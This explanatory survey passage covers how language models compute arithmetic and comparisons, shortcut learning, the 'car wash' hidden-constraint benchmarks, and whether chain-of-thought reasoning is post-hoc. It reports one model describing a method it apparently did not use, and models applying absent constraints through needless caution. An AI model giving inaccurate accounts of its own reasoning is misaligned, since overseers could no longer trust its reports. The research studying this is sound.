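Here $s$ is the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ is the probability of the ending $y$. The average score over 10,000 sentences was 0.817 out of a maximum of 1.

The researchers looked for the components responsible by giving one component at a time the input it would have received if the war had begun in 1701. A component that normally raises the logits of years after 1732 would then raise those of years after 1701, including impossible ones such as 1715. They identified seven attention heads, which copy the start year to the end of the sentence, and the last four MLPs, which raise the logits of later years.

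When this circuit received the real start year and the rest of the model received 1701, the model kept about 89% of its score. In the reverse experiment the score fell to −0.366, so the model mostly favoured impossible years.

These MLPs need more than one neuron to do the comparison. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern of increases and decreases to the logits of the possible years, and the start year changes only the pattern's strength. The correct pattern has a step at 32 for a war that began in 1732 and at 80 for one that began in 1780, so one neuron can't produce both. But neurons with different patterns can produce the step together. In one MLP with 3,072 neurons, the ten most important added up to a rough step in about the right place.

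The model uses much the same circuit for other sentences, such as one giving a range of prices, but it also uses the circuit where it shouldn't. When a sentence gave the year a war ended and the model had to fill in the year it started, the model still favoured later years. It made the same mistake with years BC, which should count down. The given year clearly affects the answer, so the model isn't just associating wars with typical dates. But the wording seems to trigger the circuit even when the correct answer is a smaller number.

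Hanna and colleagues place the circuit between memorisation and general mathematical ability. They point out that the MLPs could work as a lookup table that stores a memorised set of later years for each start year.

### Small rules that add up

The same division of labour appears in larger models. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =", concentrating on Llama 3 8B. A few attention heads bring the two numbers and the minus sign to the last token, and MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer there. The output of each MLP is a sum over its neurons:

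$$\text{output} = \sum_n a_n v_n$$

The activation $a_n$ depends on the prompt. The vector $v_n$ is fixed, and adding it raises the logits of some tokens and lowers others.

One neuron in layer 24, for example, is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, when the result leaves a certain remainder after division, or when the two numbers are equal. The researchers call each rule a heuristic and the collection a "bag of heuristics".

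Many weak rules can single out one answer. Suppose that just three neurons respond to "226 − 68 =" and that each adds 1 to the logits of the numbers it favours:

| Numbers the neuron favours | 148 | 153 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 to 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 140 to 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ending in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The correct answer, 158, scores 1 higher than each of the others, which makes it about 2.7 times as likely as any one of them. The real model needs many more neurons. For each of the four basic operations, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to at least one recognisable rule.

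The researchers then tested whether the rules matter by turning neurons off. Turning off every neuron of one type, such as those that respond to an even first number, cut accuracy on problems where the rule applies by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems generally fell less. Each problem activates several types of rule, which is probably why accuracy didn't fall further.

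In a second test, the researchers worked out which rules should apply to each problem and turned off neurons from all of those types together. This reduced accuracy far more than turning off the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, turning off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. The result was the same at every stage of training they checked, so the heuristics don't seem to have replaced an earlier method.

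It is less clear why Llama 3 8B makes mistakes. The problems it got wrong had more applicable neurons than those it got right, but together the neurons boosted the correct answer slightly less.

The word "heuristic" may also make the mechanism sound cruder than it is. A neuron can't respond to results between 150 and 180 unless something has already estimated the difference between the two numbers. A list of neurons and their rules doesn't explain how the model makes that estimate.

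Subhash, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposes a more orderly mechanism, in which models represent numbers as points on a helix. In a simple version, the number $n$ has the coordinates

$$\left(n,\ \cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

If $T$ is 10, the circular part repeats every ten numbers and so represents the last digit, while the first coordinate represents overall size. The model can then add two numbers by adding their angles, much as seven hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock. Nikankin and colleagues consider similar wave-like features, reported in an earlier study, to be only part of the mechanism. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a neuron that reads the last digit from a helix could look like one that follows a rule about remainders.

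The account may also depend on how a model splits numbers into tokens. Llama 3 8B treats each whole number up to 1,000 as one token. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model that reads one digit at a time might add differently, since the methods people learn at school handle digits separately.

### The same sum in symbols, words and code

The form of a problem can greatly affect a model's accuracy. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 75% of a set of multiplications written in symbols, 97% when they were written in Python code and 65% when they were word problems. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) investigated whether the model uses different neurons for each form.

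In three Llama 3 models, separate searches for the neurons important to arithmetic in symbols, words and code found some neurons in all three formats. Ablating these shared neurons badly damaged the models' arithmetic, whereas ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect.

Next they collected problems that a model had solved in words or code but got wrong in symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

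Despite these figures, the transfer may not show that the model calculates the answer to both versions of a problem in the same way. Both versions have the same answer, and neurons in the later layers may already hold it. Copying these neurons could therefore transfer a finished answer, which would show only that the model writes its answers in a common form.

On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama 3 8B had exactly the same types of rule in all three forms (53.9% for addition and 20–25% for the other operations). Most of the remaining neurons had some types in common. Naganna and colleagues therefore have good evidence that the forms share neurons, but weaker evidence that each neuron has the same function in all of them.

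### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, and Lindsey and colleagues took the analysis further. When the model completes "36+59=", two paths work in parallel:

1. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
2. The other path works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "lookup table" feature for that pair, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.
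3. Both paths raise the logits of the numbers that fit. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

Each path needs to compute only part of the answer. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would lead to 95, because the nearest alternatives ending in 5 are 85 and 105. The estimate of 92 is off by 3, but the last digit corrects it. The small rules in Llama 3 8B work the same way, except that here two groups of features split the task neatly.

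The lookup feature seems to represent a general step in addition rather than a memory of this particular sum. It is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. One citation was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which published its first volume in 1960. To predict the year of volume 36, the model can add 36 to 1959, which gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model instead predicted 1998, which ends in 8 as the sum of 9 and 9 does. A memorised link between the volume and its year would not explain that change.

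The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. In the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9". But they also activate other features that use the 9 in the multiplication, and the model answers 27.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model to answer 36 + 59 in one word, then asked how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for its one-word answer showed the same features as before, with one path for rough size and another for the last digit. The method the model described, though correct, was apparently not the one it had used.

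Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests this may be because models learn to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, but have to develop their own methods for doing it in their activations. An attribution graph captures only part of what a model does, so the model might have done some carrying that the graph missed. Still, a description that mentions only carrying leaves out the two paths the researchers found.

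Even when a prompt supplies a rule, a correct sum doesn't show that the model followed it. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) gave models a rule for adding numbers one digit at a time and told them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it carried out the rule correctly in only 24 of those 90 cases. A single wrong step counted as a failure, so in the other 66 cases the model may have made a slip in writing out the steps, or it may have found the sum another way. With 35-digit numbers, it got only 39% of the sums right, although the rule was the same.

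Barman and colleagues connect this to an argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 might have been using "quus", a rule that matches addition for those numbers but gives 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. Every sum they have done fits both rules. In the same way, a high score on short sums fits both a general method of addition and a set of heuristics that works only for short numbers.

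### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

A comparison between measured quantities involves numbers and units. In "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?", 110 is the larger number, but the metre is the larger unit. Sasaki and colleagues studied questions like this in seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They measured how far apart two quantities are with the Quantity Margin:

$$QM = \log r_1 - \log r_2 + \log s_1 - \log s_2$$

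Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the numbers, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sizes of the units, and the logarithms are to base 10. A positive margin means that the first quantity is larger. If the researchers measure the units in metres, a centimetre is 0.01 and a metre is 1, so for 110 cm and 1.2 m

$$QM = \log 110 - \log 1.2 + \log 0.01 - \log 1 \approx 2.04 - 0.08 - 2 - 0 = -0.04$$

The margin is negative because 1.2 m is longer, and small because the two lengths are close. A margin of −1 would mean that the second length was ten times the first.

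The models were much better at comparing unequal quantities. In one test, accuracy was 100% for margins between 1 and 2 in either direction, about 87% for margins between 0.2 and 0.5, and 75–79% for margins below 0.2. The order of the options mattered much less than it did for rivers. When the researchers swapped the two quantities, Qwen3-4B-Base still chose the same quantity 94% of the time.

The drop in accuracy doesn't show that the models use heuristics. A model might convert both quantities to the same unit and compare them by the correct rule, but represent them too imprecisely to separate 1.1 m from 1.2 m. The surrogate models described earlier provide a better test. These are fuller results for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths, where "close questions" have a margin of 0.2 or less in either direction:

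| Information given to the surrogate | $R^2$, all questions | $R^2$, close questions |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity Margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both lengths on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Sizes of the number and unit differences | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Signs of the number and unit differences | 0.817 | 0.763 |

The last surrogate uses much less information than the others. It predicts the model's preference for the first quantity from

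$$b + w_n\,\mathrm{sign}(\log r_1 - \log r_2) + w_u\,\mathrm{sign}(\log s_1 - \log s_2)$$

where $b$ is a constant and $w_n$ and $w_u$ are the weights of the two cues. Only which number is larger and which unit is larger matter, not by how much. Suppose the question changes from 110 cm against 1.2 m to 130 cm against 1.2 m. The correct answer changes, but the surrogate's prediction does not, because 110 and 130 are both larger than 1.2. Since this surrogate predicted the model's preferences best, the model seems to rely heavily on cues that can't always give the right answer.

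The comparison somewhat disadvantages the Quantity Margin because these surrogates can only fit straight lines. A model that compared lengths perfectly might strongly prefer the longer one even when the difference was tiny. Its preference would then jump at a margin of zero, which a straight line would fit badly. Sasaki and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with small neural networks, which can fit curves and steps. On close questions, the $R^2$ for the Quantity Margin rose to 0.356, compared with 0.736 for the sizes of the number and unit differences. The use of straight lines therefore explains only part of the original gap. Two questions with the same margin can produce different preferences, depending on the numbers and units that make up the margin.

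Exact comparison could also explain some of the signs' success. If a question uses the same unit twice, as in "110 cm or 120 cm", the larger number belongs to the longer length. A stricter test would include only close questions with two different metric units. In those questions the number and unit cues always disagree, so a rule based only on their signs should be right about half the time.

The signs do not work equally well for every set of units. When the questions mixed metric and imperial lengths, the surrogate based on signs had an $R^2$ of −0.06 on close questions, slightly worse than always predicting the average. This may be because knowing which unit is larger helps little when the units are nearly the same length, like a yard and a metre. A surrogate that used the rough size of the differences reached 0.303, and one that used a broad collection of heuristics reached 0.636. There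 is fairly general evidence for number and unit cues, but not for using only their signs.

### What the interventions can and cannot show

Sasaki and colleagues also used distributed alignment search, which learns which part of the activations to swap, to test whether the models represent the two differences separately. Each test took the number difference from one source question and the unit difference from another. Suppose the first source is "500 mm or 5 mm", with a number difference of 2, and the second is "3 m or 7 km", with a unit difference of −3. These add up to −1, so after the swap the model should choose the second quantity in the base question, whatever it chose before.

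The researchers compared this hypothesis with others, using the same pairs of base questions and predicted answers for each. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the swaps produced the predicted answer 89.1% of the time for the hypothesis based on number and unit differences, 80.8% for the hypothesis that the model puts both lengths on a common scale, and 77.7% for the hypothesis that it keeps both numbers and both units separate. Chance was 50%. The swaps worked best at the last token of the second unit, the first point at which the model has read everything it needs.

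These results are good evidence about which parts of the problem the model represents, but they don't show that it combines those parts inexactly. The rule in the intervention test was to choose the first quantity if

$$(\log r_1 - \log r_2) + (\log s_1 - \log s_2) > 0$$

The left side is the Quantity Margin with its terms reordered. A model that calculated both differences exactly and added them would therefore always be right, and it could pass the intervention test perfectly. The case for inexact cues rests on the surrogates, in which the signs of the differences predicted preferences better than the exact sum of the differences did.

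Sasaki and colleagues state that their methods do not rule out exact computation, and that a model could use it alongside heuristics. They prefer the heuristic account because it explains the models' behaviour better than the alternatives they tested.

### Relevant cues without an exact rule

A model that uses a weighted sum of number and unit cues is not relying on associative priming, because both cues are relevant to the question. Changing 110 cm to 110 km should change the answer, and it changes the unit cue in the right direction. It would be priming if an earlier mention of metres made the answer "1.2 m" more likely.

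But the weighted sum isn't an exact algorithm either. Adding up the signs of two differences fails for some close pairs whatever the weights are, whereas converting both lengths to centimetres works for any pair. These failures are why Sasaki and colleagues call the cues heuristics, which they define as comparison rules that give the wrong answer for at least one pair of quantities. Nikankin and colleagues instead use "heuristic" for the pattern of inputs that activates a neuron.

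Inexact cues can combine to give an exact answer if each provides information the others lack. When Claude adds 36 and 59, a rough estimate narrows the sum to a range, and the last digit identifies the exact number within it. The signs of the number and unit differences between two measured quantities don't complement each other in this way. They show only which quantity has the larger number and which has the larger unit. If the signs disagree, the answer depends on the sizes of the differences.

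A model that writes out its reasoning can convert the units explicitly. Sasaki and colleagues gave examples from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which was trained to reason before answering. When it compared 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it converted the first length to 45.97 mm and correctly chose the second as longer. When it compared 53.358 cm with 0.047 mm, it converted the units but also wrote that 0.047 mm is a tiny fraction of a millimetre, which was enough to show which length was greater.

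## Shortcut learning and conditions the model overlooks

A neural network trained to recognise cows may learn to detect grass instead, because most photographs of cows show them in fields. It then does well on similar photographs but misses a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls this shortcut learning and defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions.

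In one example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used the shapes, the positions or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller, but it learned to use the positions. It classified new pictures correctly if they had the same layout, but could only guess when the layout changed. Researchers usually test a model on examples from the same source as its training data, so shortcuts can go unnoticed.

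Animals can fool researchers in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze using subtle differences in colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint. Adapting a rule from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan, Geirhos and colleagues recommend not crediting a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would adequately explain its results.

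### Why training favours shortcuts

Training changes a network to reduce its errors on the training data. Once the network has learned a rule that is right on 95% of the examples, few errors remain to push it toward a better one. Geirhos and colleagues add that the usual training methods favour simple functions.

A network's choice of cue depends on how easily it can extract the cue as well as on how often the cue is right. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call these properties availability and predictivity. They trained networks on artificial data with two features, a core feature and a shortcut, and defined the predictivity of a feature $z$ as

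$$\rho = P(y = \mathrm{sign}(z))$$

where $y$ is the correct label, either +1 or −1. To make the shortcut more available, they amplified its signal in the input. They then measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than an ideal classifier would, because even an ideal classifier makes some use of a less reliable feature.

The core feature was right 90% of the time. When the shortcut was right only 85% of the time but had 64 times the signal, the networks relied on it too much, and deeper networks did so more. Linear networks showed little of this bias. An image-recognition network tested on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square also relied too much on the larger shape, even when that shape's colour was the less reliable guide.

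According to *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), a model can often predict the same passage from its topic, its style or particular phrases, and a low error suggests that it has found the easiest of these cues. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues, who could predict a feature's influence on a language model from how easily the feature could be extracted before fine-tuning and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provided.

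More training data can help, but only if it makes the shortcut costly. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data:

$$\text{total length} = L(\text{rule}) + L(\text{data} \mid \text{rule})$$

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe, the correct rule takes 1,100, and the shortcut's exceptions add an average of 0.1 bits per training example. The correct rule then gives the shorter total description only after 10,000 examples. If the training data contain no exceptions, the shortcut stays shorter however much data there is. The theory also predicts that more data can sometimes do harm by making it worthwhile to learn complicated cues that are unreliable elsewhere.

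### Word overlap in the HANS test

A well-known example of shortcut learning comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. A model that assumes a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words would get the first pair right and the second pair wrong.

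In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found that MNLI, a standard training set for this task, contained 2,158 examples that fit the word-overlap rule and only 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of the 261, the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those examples with a separate rule about negation and keep the word-overlap rule.

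The researchers then built a test called HANS, in which word overlap gives the right answer half the time. They tried it on four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. All four did well on MNLI's test questions. On HANS, they were nearly always right when the overlap rule was right, but mostly scored below 10% when it was wrong. Guessing would have given 50%, so the low scores are evidence that the models consistently followed a wrong rule.

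BERT got 0% on sentences that swapped the subject and object, although another study had found that it could distinguish subjects from objects. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data reduced the errors, so the main problem was probably that MNLI had too few examples that required the models to use the grammatical information they represented.

The failure is still easy to reproduce with BERT. In *UNMASK* (2026), a version of the model scored 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on the HANS questions where word overlap misleads. Training designed to counteract automatically discovered shortcuts raised accuracy on those questions to 54.3%, a big improvement but only slightly better than guessing. Results differed widely between runs.

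### When a heuristic is a shortcut

Like many heuristics, "Walk if it's close, drive if it's far" is useful. It works for most errands but fails when the errand requires a car for a reason other than distance. Whether it counts as a shortcut therefore depends on which errands the model is supposed to handle. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution depends on the observer. Similarly, a direct link from Dallas to Austin is a shortcut only in a test of whether the model first identifies the state.

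The term "shortcut" also implies that the model learned the rule because it worked on the training data. McCoy and colleagues could count the examples in MNLI that supported the word-overlap rule. Nobody has done the same for walking and driving in a large language model's training data, so a shortcut is a plausible explanation of the following failure but not an established one.

### The car wash question

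In February 2026, people on social media shared a question about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to the nearest car wash, 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, 42 of the models recommended walking when Opper asked each of them once. Only five were consistently right across repeated trials.

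In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the question to seven open-weight models. They made each model answer immediately and recorded $s$, the log-odds in favour of walking. With the car wash 100 m away, six of the models preferred walking for all six wordings. The researchers also asked about filling the tank at a petrol station and replacing a flat tyre at a tyre shop. Across the three errands, these six models answered 9 of 108 questions correctly.

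The first version of *The Model Says Walk* reported that the distance had 9 to 38 times as much influence as the goal of washing the car. The researchers calculated this by replacing each phrase in turn and comparing the changes in log-odds. The revised version treats the result as qualitative, because the ratio depends on the replacement text. In the six failing models, the ratio ranged from 8.7 to 38 when the replacements were "100km away from my home" and "buy a coffee", but from 1.2 to 19 with the vaguer "not far from my home" and "take care of something". Changing the distance to 100 km is extreme, while "not far" still suggests a short walk.

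### Changing only the distance

A better test varies only the distance. Li and colleagues used 14 distances from 10 m to 100 km, both for a trip to buy coffee, where the answer should depend on distance, and for a trip to the car wash, where driving is always correct because the car has to be there. This requirement is the constraint, an unstated condition that rules out the tempting answer of walking.

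If the constraint decides the answer, $s$ should be negative for the car wash at every distance. If the constraint is just one more cue, the two curves should have a similar shape, with

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

where $d$ is the distance and $\delta$ is a roughly constant shift towards driving. The results fit the second description better. The correlation between the curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, and the average shift from −2.0 to −10.1. These are the figures for five of the models:

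| Model | Coffee, 10 m | Car wash, 10 m | Average shift | Prefers driving to the car wash from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models that recommended driving to the car wash at every distance. But the constraint shifted its log-odds by about the same amount as in Qwen3.5-27B, which got the question wrong. GPT-OSS-120B had only a weak preference for walking to begin with, even to a coffee shop 10 m away, so a small shift was enough to make it recommend driving.

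The tyre shop result supports this explanation. The constraint shifted GPT-OSS-120B's log-odds by only −0.5 on average, and the model favoured walking when the shop was 10 m away. If it had applied a firm rule about needing the car, it should have passed this test too.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Any two curves that fall with distance will correlate to some extent, and the shift is not constant. In Qwen3-4B it was −13.9 at 10 m, against an average of −10.1. A model that applied the constraint correctly might also become more confident about driving as the distance grew, because it would have two reasons to drive. The clearest evidence is that six models changed their answer with distance even though the correct answer stayed the same.

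A model that adds up cues can still choose correctly if it gives the constraint enough weight. In another test, the researchers varied the price charged by a cheaper shop that could not provide the service the customer needed. The curves with and without the constraint again had similar shapes, but five of six models chose correctly at every price.

### Applying a constraint that isn't there

To see how common such failures are, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts called the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) and tested 14 models. On the 142 basic questions with a hidden constraint, the average score was 84.2%. The models did worst when some object had to be present, such as the car at the car wash, scoring 61.5% compared with 82–93% on the other types. In 19 scenarios written with a strong, medium and weak version of the misleading cue, average accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strongest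 version to 84.3% with the weakest.

A model can give the correct answer without using the constraint. For example, it might recommend driving for every errand, even buying a gift card at the car wash. HOB contained versions without the constraint, but they usually changed too many other things. Only 4 of the 100 pairs the researchers checked were close enough to count as minimal pairs.

They therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios in which a small edit removes the constraint. In one, "couch" becomes "lamp", which a person can carry. Human raters had to agree on the best action in both versions. If $p_A$ is the probability that a model chooses the action the constraint requires when the constraint is active, and $p_R$ is the probability that it chooses the same action when the constraint has been removed, then

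$$\text{selectivity } S = p_A - p_R, \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{p_A + (1 - p_R)}{2} = \frac{1 + S}{2}$$

Claude Opus 4.6 had a $p_A$ of 1.00 and a $p_R$ of 0.18. Its selectivity was therefore about 0.82 and its balanced accuracy about 0.91. A model that always chose the cautious action would also have a $p_A$ of 1.00, but its selectivity would be 0 and its balanced accuracy 0.5.

| | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
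|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

Of the ten models, DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity and Llama 4 Scout the lowest. All ten applied absent constraints in 12–39% of trials, an error Li and colleagues call over-activation. This is the opposite of the car wash failure, and every model made it more often. Scoring only the questions with an active constraint hides this error. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on those questions but fourth in balanced accuracy.

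The models also still made the car wash type of error. When an object had to be present, they chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 92–100% for the other types of constraint. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

The human score is probably too high to be a fair target, because the same ratings determined which scenarios were included in the test. Selectivity treats both errors as equally serious, but driving to buy a gift card only wastes a little fuel, while walking to the car wash leaves the car unwashed.

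### Prompts that seem to help

Some prompts greatly improve accuracy on the original question. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 m away. It was wrong in all 20 trials. When Jo told it to set out the situation, task, action and result, it was right in 85% of trials. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that, with the same instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 100 correct answers out of 100, but only 0–30% were correct when the instructions were part of a longer prompt written for a product. The correct answer in both studies was always "drive", so the results don't show whether the instructions made the model account for the constraint or just made it more likely to answer "drive".

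Li and colleagues tested three prompts with four models on both versions of the CORE-100 scenarios. The prompts told the model to think step by step, to list the conditions needed for the goal, or to break the goal into steps or resources. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model improved selectivity significantly after correction for multiple tests. Breaking down the goal raised the selectivity of DeepSeek R1 by 0.041. Six of the 12 estimated effects were negative.

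Listing conditions seemed to help GPT-5.4 on HOB, where the share of prompts it answered correctly in all ten trials rose from 65.8% to 74.8%. On CORE-100, the same prompt raised $p_A$ by only 0.004 and $p_R$ by 0.049, so selectivity fell. GPT-5.4 had plenty of room to improve, as it chose correctly in only 47% of trials when an object had to be present. The two tests differ in their questions, answer format and scoring, and Li and colleagues could not determine which difference mattered.

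A fourth prompt asked models to imagine that the most important resource or place was unavailable. It raised DeepSeek R1's over-activation by 0.31 and hardly changed its accuracy when the constraint was active. A test without the second version of each scenario would not have shown this increase.

Automatic grading can also distort the results. When the researchers told a grading model about the constraint, it wrongly rejected 95 of 96 correct answers to the versions without the constraint. It made no such errors when they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the response. This may help explain why *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), which used questions based on HOB and a language model as the grader, found much greater harm from similar prompts. In that study, prompting widened the gap between accuracy with and without the constraint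 by 28 to 65 percentage points.

### Newer models

The CORE-100 results, from July 2026, do not include some stronger models that were already available. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested two of these, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 1,145 impossible requests, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling an electric car with petrol. The prompts surrounded the problem with numbers that invited calculation.

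Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, identifying the problem and declining the task 54.8% of the time, compared with 45.5% for GPT-5.5. Not all errors came from failing to notice the problem, since GLM-5.1 recognised it but went along with the request in 44.0% of cases. These figures don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because the researchers selected prompts that had made a model fail. Every request was also impossible, so a model that objected to everything would have scored very well.

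Evidence on how newer models answer the original question is mostly anecdotal. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a poll of four models, Claude Fable 5 recommended walking and GPT-5.5 recommended driving. In another Opper poll with different wording, Claude Fable 5 recommended driving and called the question a classic trick. Because the question is now famous, a model may answer correctly by recalling it.

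### What an internal test would need

Li and colleagues say that their claims concern behaviour, not internal computation. A shift in the log-odds could have several causes. The model might represent the fact that the car has to be at the car wash but give it too little weight. The words "car washed" might also make "drive" more likely by association, without any representation of where the car has to be. The coffee question doesn't mention a car, so comparing it with the car wash question can't rule out this kind of priming.

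A test of the model's internal activations could begin with minimal pairs like those in CORE-100. For example, two questions could ask whether to walk or drive to a friend's home 100 m away, one with a couch to deliver and the other with a lamp. A researcher would look for activations that represent whether the person can carry the object, then swap them between the questions. If this variable decides the answer, putting the couch's value into the lamp question should produce "drive" at every distance. If it is only a weighted cue, the swap should shift the log-odds, but the answer should still depend on distance. The swap should also work between scenarios with different objects and options. Otherwise, it might only transfer the word "drive" or a general preference for caution.

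Li, Krishnan and Padman started on this with two open-weight models. Probes predicted whether the constraint applied with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B. But the two versions of a HOB question usually differ in many words, so the probes may have picked up differences in wording. A probe can also learn the task by itself. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this with a different kind of selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on random ones.

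The researchers also copied activations from a prompt that stated the constraint into one that did not. In Qwen3-14B, this raised the log-odds of the correct answer from 1.4 to 7.8. Copying the same activations into a question that did not involve the constraint lowered the log-odds of its correct answer by only 0.84. This small drop counts against the simplest explanation, that the copied activations contained a finished answer. Differences in wording between the questions could still explain some of the difference between the two results.

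In GPT-OSS-20B, copying the activations had almost no effect. Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that this model represents the constraint but doesn't use it. However, they replaced the activations at only one layer and one token position, so the model may use information about the constraint that it stores elsewhere.

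## Whether written reasoning computes the answer or follows it

Suppose a model has to judge whether "Lionel Messi shot a free throw" is a plausible sentence. It writes that Messi plays football and that free throws belong to basketball, then concludes that the sentence is implausible. This conclusion may depend on the two facts the model has just written. Or "implausible" may be a pre-committed answer, meaning that it was fixed in the model's activations while the model processed the question, and the written argument was then generated to fit it.

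The text can look the same either way, so researchers have to interfere with it or look inside the model. They use four main tests:

| Test | If the text computes the answer | If the answer came first |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or corrupt the reasoning | The answer often changes | The answer stays the same |
| Stop the reasoning early | The model can't yet give its final answer | The model gives its final answer at once |
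| Probe the activations before the reasoning | The probe does little better than chance | The probe predicts the final answer |
| Steer along the probe's direction | The answer rarely changes | The answer changes, whatever the facts |

Written reasoning can also fall between these two cases, as when a model leans towards one answer and changes it as it writes. Researchers also plant hints to test whether the text mentions everything that influenced the answer, which is a separate question.

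### Removing or corrupting the reasoning

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the final answer changed. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied with the task and the size of the model, and some larger models gave the same answer despite the changes.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran similar tests on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They replaced the reasoning either with an ellipsis or with a slightly altered version that pointed to the wrong answer. The models had to spot anachronisms (such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima), work out the order of objects from clues, judge whether an action is socially acceptable, and judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Every question had two possible answers.

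| Task | Average accuracy without reasoning | Average accuracy with reasoning | Answers changed by removal | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78% | 80% | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical deduction | 69% | 78% | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social judgments | 86% | 86% | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 72% | 82% | 10–52% | 16–54% |

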